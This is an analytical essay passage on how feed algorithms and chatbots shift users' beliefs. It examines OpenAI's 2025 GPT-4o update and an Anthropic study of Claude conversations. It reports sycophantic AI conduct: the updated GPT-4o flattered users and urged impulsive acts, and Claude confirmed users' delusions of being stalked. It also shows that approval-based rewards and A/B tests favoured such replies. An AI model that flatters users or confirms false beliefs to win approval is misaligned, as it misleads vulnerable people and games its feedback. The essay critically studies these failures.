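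It is harder to tell whether the algorithm changed people's beliefs or their desires. A person's policy priorities can shift because of a change in belief, even though they look like desires. Someone who sees many posts about crime may come to think that crime is more common, and so rank it higher, while wanting safe streets as much as before. That person has learned something if the posts were accurate, but if they exaggerated, the person resembles Alice, whose assistant gave her a false picture of her health. The survey covered people's views on current events and did not separate these possibilities.

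The results give Russell only limited support. A deployed algorithm did increase engagement and change opinions, something zdgroff had doubted current systems could do to any useful extent. But the researchers didn't measure whether people became more predictable, and one might have expected partisanship to rise if the algorithm had worked by turning moderates into partisans.

The results fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that the algorithm promotes popular posts, which increases engagement immediately and may change opinions as a side effect. Posts in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes on average, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. The effects also seem to have been confined to Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. The algorithm showed both groups more activists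 from their own side, so if it had raised its score by making people more extreme, it should have had some success with Democrats too.

Gauthier and colleagues mention another experiment on X, in which independent researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility toward political opponents up or down the feed. This influenced how people felt about the other party. Feeds can therefore affect attitudes that did not change in the seven-week experiment, but here researchers chose the new order for that purpose, and no algorithm had learned it from clicks.

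### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described in some detail what happened when it gave more weight to users' approval in a chatbot. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that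 it did so in general.

Changes that are harmless separately can together make training favor flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the new signal, from ratings, scores the flattering reply 0.75 points higher after weighting. The candid reply still wins by 0.25. If another change halves the main signal's preference for candor, the candid reply would win by 0.5 without the ratings, but with them the flattering reply wins by 0.25. Ratings can therefore decide what a model learns without dominating the objective.

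Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to its users' approval than to its testers' impressions and released the model.

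An A/B test of this kind can't detect that a model has become too eager to please. The test measures whether people like the new version more, and a sycophantic model scores well by pleasing them. Adding users or running the test longer would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, unless people had tired of the flattery.

OpenAI's information from the first weekend after its GPT-4o update included users' feedback. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first post about the update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

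OpenAI then promised to change how it approves releases.

- It would add tests for sycophancy to those it runs before a release.
- Problems with a model's behavior, including its personality and honesty, could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good.
- Some users would be able to volunteer to try new versions early and give direct feedback.
- Hands-on testing by experts would count for more in the final decision.

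The episode is the best evidence from a real product that rewarding approval can make a chatbot more sycophantic. But it is still one company's early explanation of a release that combined several changes. OpenAI doesn't report training a version with every change except the ratings, which would show how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't report what happened to the users. Randomized trials suggest that a few days with a sycophantic chatbot could have left some people surer that they were right in a quarrel, but nobody seems to have checked whether this happened.

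### A week of conversations with Claude

Researchers have to read the conversations, or have a model read them, to find out what people were being told. Mrinank Sharma, who had led the 2023 study of sycophancy in five AI assistants, did this with colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and at outside institutions. They analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

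They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions.

- Reality distortion means that the person may come to believe something false. In severe cases, Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- Value judgment distortion means that the person hands moral judgments to Claude, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion means that the person hands over decisions or actions that express their values, such as what to write to someone they love.

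Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations where distortion could not matter, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

| Potential distortion | Moderate | Severe |
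|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates, from Anthropic's summary of the study, are averages over everything people use Claude for. About 40% of conversations involved software development, where such cases were very rare. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion according to the paper, or about 9.5% according to a chart in Anthropic's summary.

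False beliefs most often came from sycophantic agreement, and Claude rarely invented facts. In some conversations, people presented evidence that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it treated glances and emoji as proof that someone was in love with the user. People usually sought this agreement and built on it, so the distortion tended to grow as the conversation went on.

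Sharma and colleagues call what they measured "disempowerment potential" because the labels describe conversations, not their effects. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message and sends it unchanged may be avoiding their own judgment, or may have found the words they wanted. The label for actions would apply to both cases if the person did this often enough. To tell the two cases apart, the researchers would need to know what the person values, which a transcript rarely shows.

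The researchers therefore also looked for signs in the conversations that people had been affected. About 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720, contained signs that a person had adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. Another 0.018%, or about 270, contained signs that someone had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

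The rates also depend on how well Opus applies the labels. On 350 test classifications, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human labeler's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe". Errors also matter more when severe cases are rare. If the process wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, these errors would account for about two thirds of the reported rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates.

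### How users rated those conversations

The researchers applied the same labels to more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The pattern was consistent across topics, so differences in how people rate conversations about, say, relationships and coding don't fully explain it.

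Ratings were well below average when people seemed to have acted against their own values or judgment, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. We would expect this if people withdraw their approval when they discover a mistake and stay satisfied when they don't. The false-belief cases are the closest evidence from products in use to the experience machine, because these people appear to be satisfied but mistaken, and their satisfaction seems to depend on the mistake.

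But some of this contrast in ratings comes from the labels, which partly sort conversations by how satisfied the user sounded. Signs of a distorted action include regret, such as "you made me do stupid things", and people who write that are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Signs of a newly adopted false belief include thanking Claude and telling it "you've opened my eyes".

The comparison for *potential* distortion avoids most of this problem, but nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more candid reply. A person who believes the government is following them may give Claude a thumbs-up for agreeing, and might also have given one for a kind and careful answer that didn't agree.

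Sharma and colleagues tested more directly whether Anthropic's training would reward such replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to confirm a doubtful claim or take over a decision, and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets. The share of distorting replies among those selected stayed about the same as the sets grew. It would have risen if the reward model tended to score such replies higher.

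This reward model did not have the bias that users' raw ratings would suggest. That is consistent with the finding that voters on a public comparison site favor agreeable answers more than paid annotators do. But the reward model did not discourage distorting replies either, and the prompts were artificial.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. The rise continued over several months, which suggests the new models weren't the only cause. A change in what people choose to rate could produce the same trend. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially distorting and 450 are complaints about simple failures. If better models eliminate 300 of the complaints, the share of potentially distorting conversations rises from 5% to about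 7%, although their number hasn't changed.

### Why a log can't measure the shift

A log records at most what happened to a person, and measuring a shift in preferences or beliefs also requires a baseline.

Suppose a man is 70% sure that his colleagues are following him. He spends the evening talking to Claude, which agrees with him, and ends up 90% sure. Claude's effect on his confidence may differ from this 20-point rise, because it depends on what he would have done otherwise. If he would have called his sister, who would have talked him down to 50%, Claude left him 40 points more confident than he would have been. If he would have spent the evening on a forum for people who believe they are being stalked, and ended up 95% sure, Claude left him 5 points less confident. Claude's reply was bad in every case. The log doesn't show what he would have done otherwise. It doesn't contain the 70%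 and 90% figures either, because people seldom tell a chatbot how sure they are.

People also choose which AI systems to use and when. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of distorted beliefs and actions were more common among users who seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it. Dependence on Claude may make people easier to mislead, but people in crisis may also turn to Claude more, judge its advice less carefully and act more rashly, regardless of its replies. The study examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't track how individual users changed over time.

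Outsiders can't easily do better, because companies decide who sees the data and how long it is kept. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to study the trend in rated ones. They have published their prompts so that others can apply the same labels, but only other chatbot companies have comparable conversations to label. The Facebook and Instagram experiments needed Meta's cooperation. Gauthier and colleagues did not need X's cooperation, but they had to rely mostly on participants' reports of which feed they had used, and X could have changed its algorithm during the experiment without telling them.

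Companies could fill much of this gap with methods they already use. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 compared people who had the new model with people who didn't, but it measured how much people liked the model they had and how they used it. If OpenAI had applied labels like Anthropic's to both groups' conversations, it might have seen that the new version confirmed more false beliefs. A questionnaire sent to both groups a month later could have shown whether people still held those beliefs.
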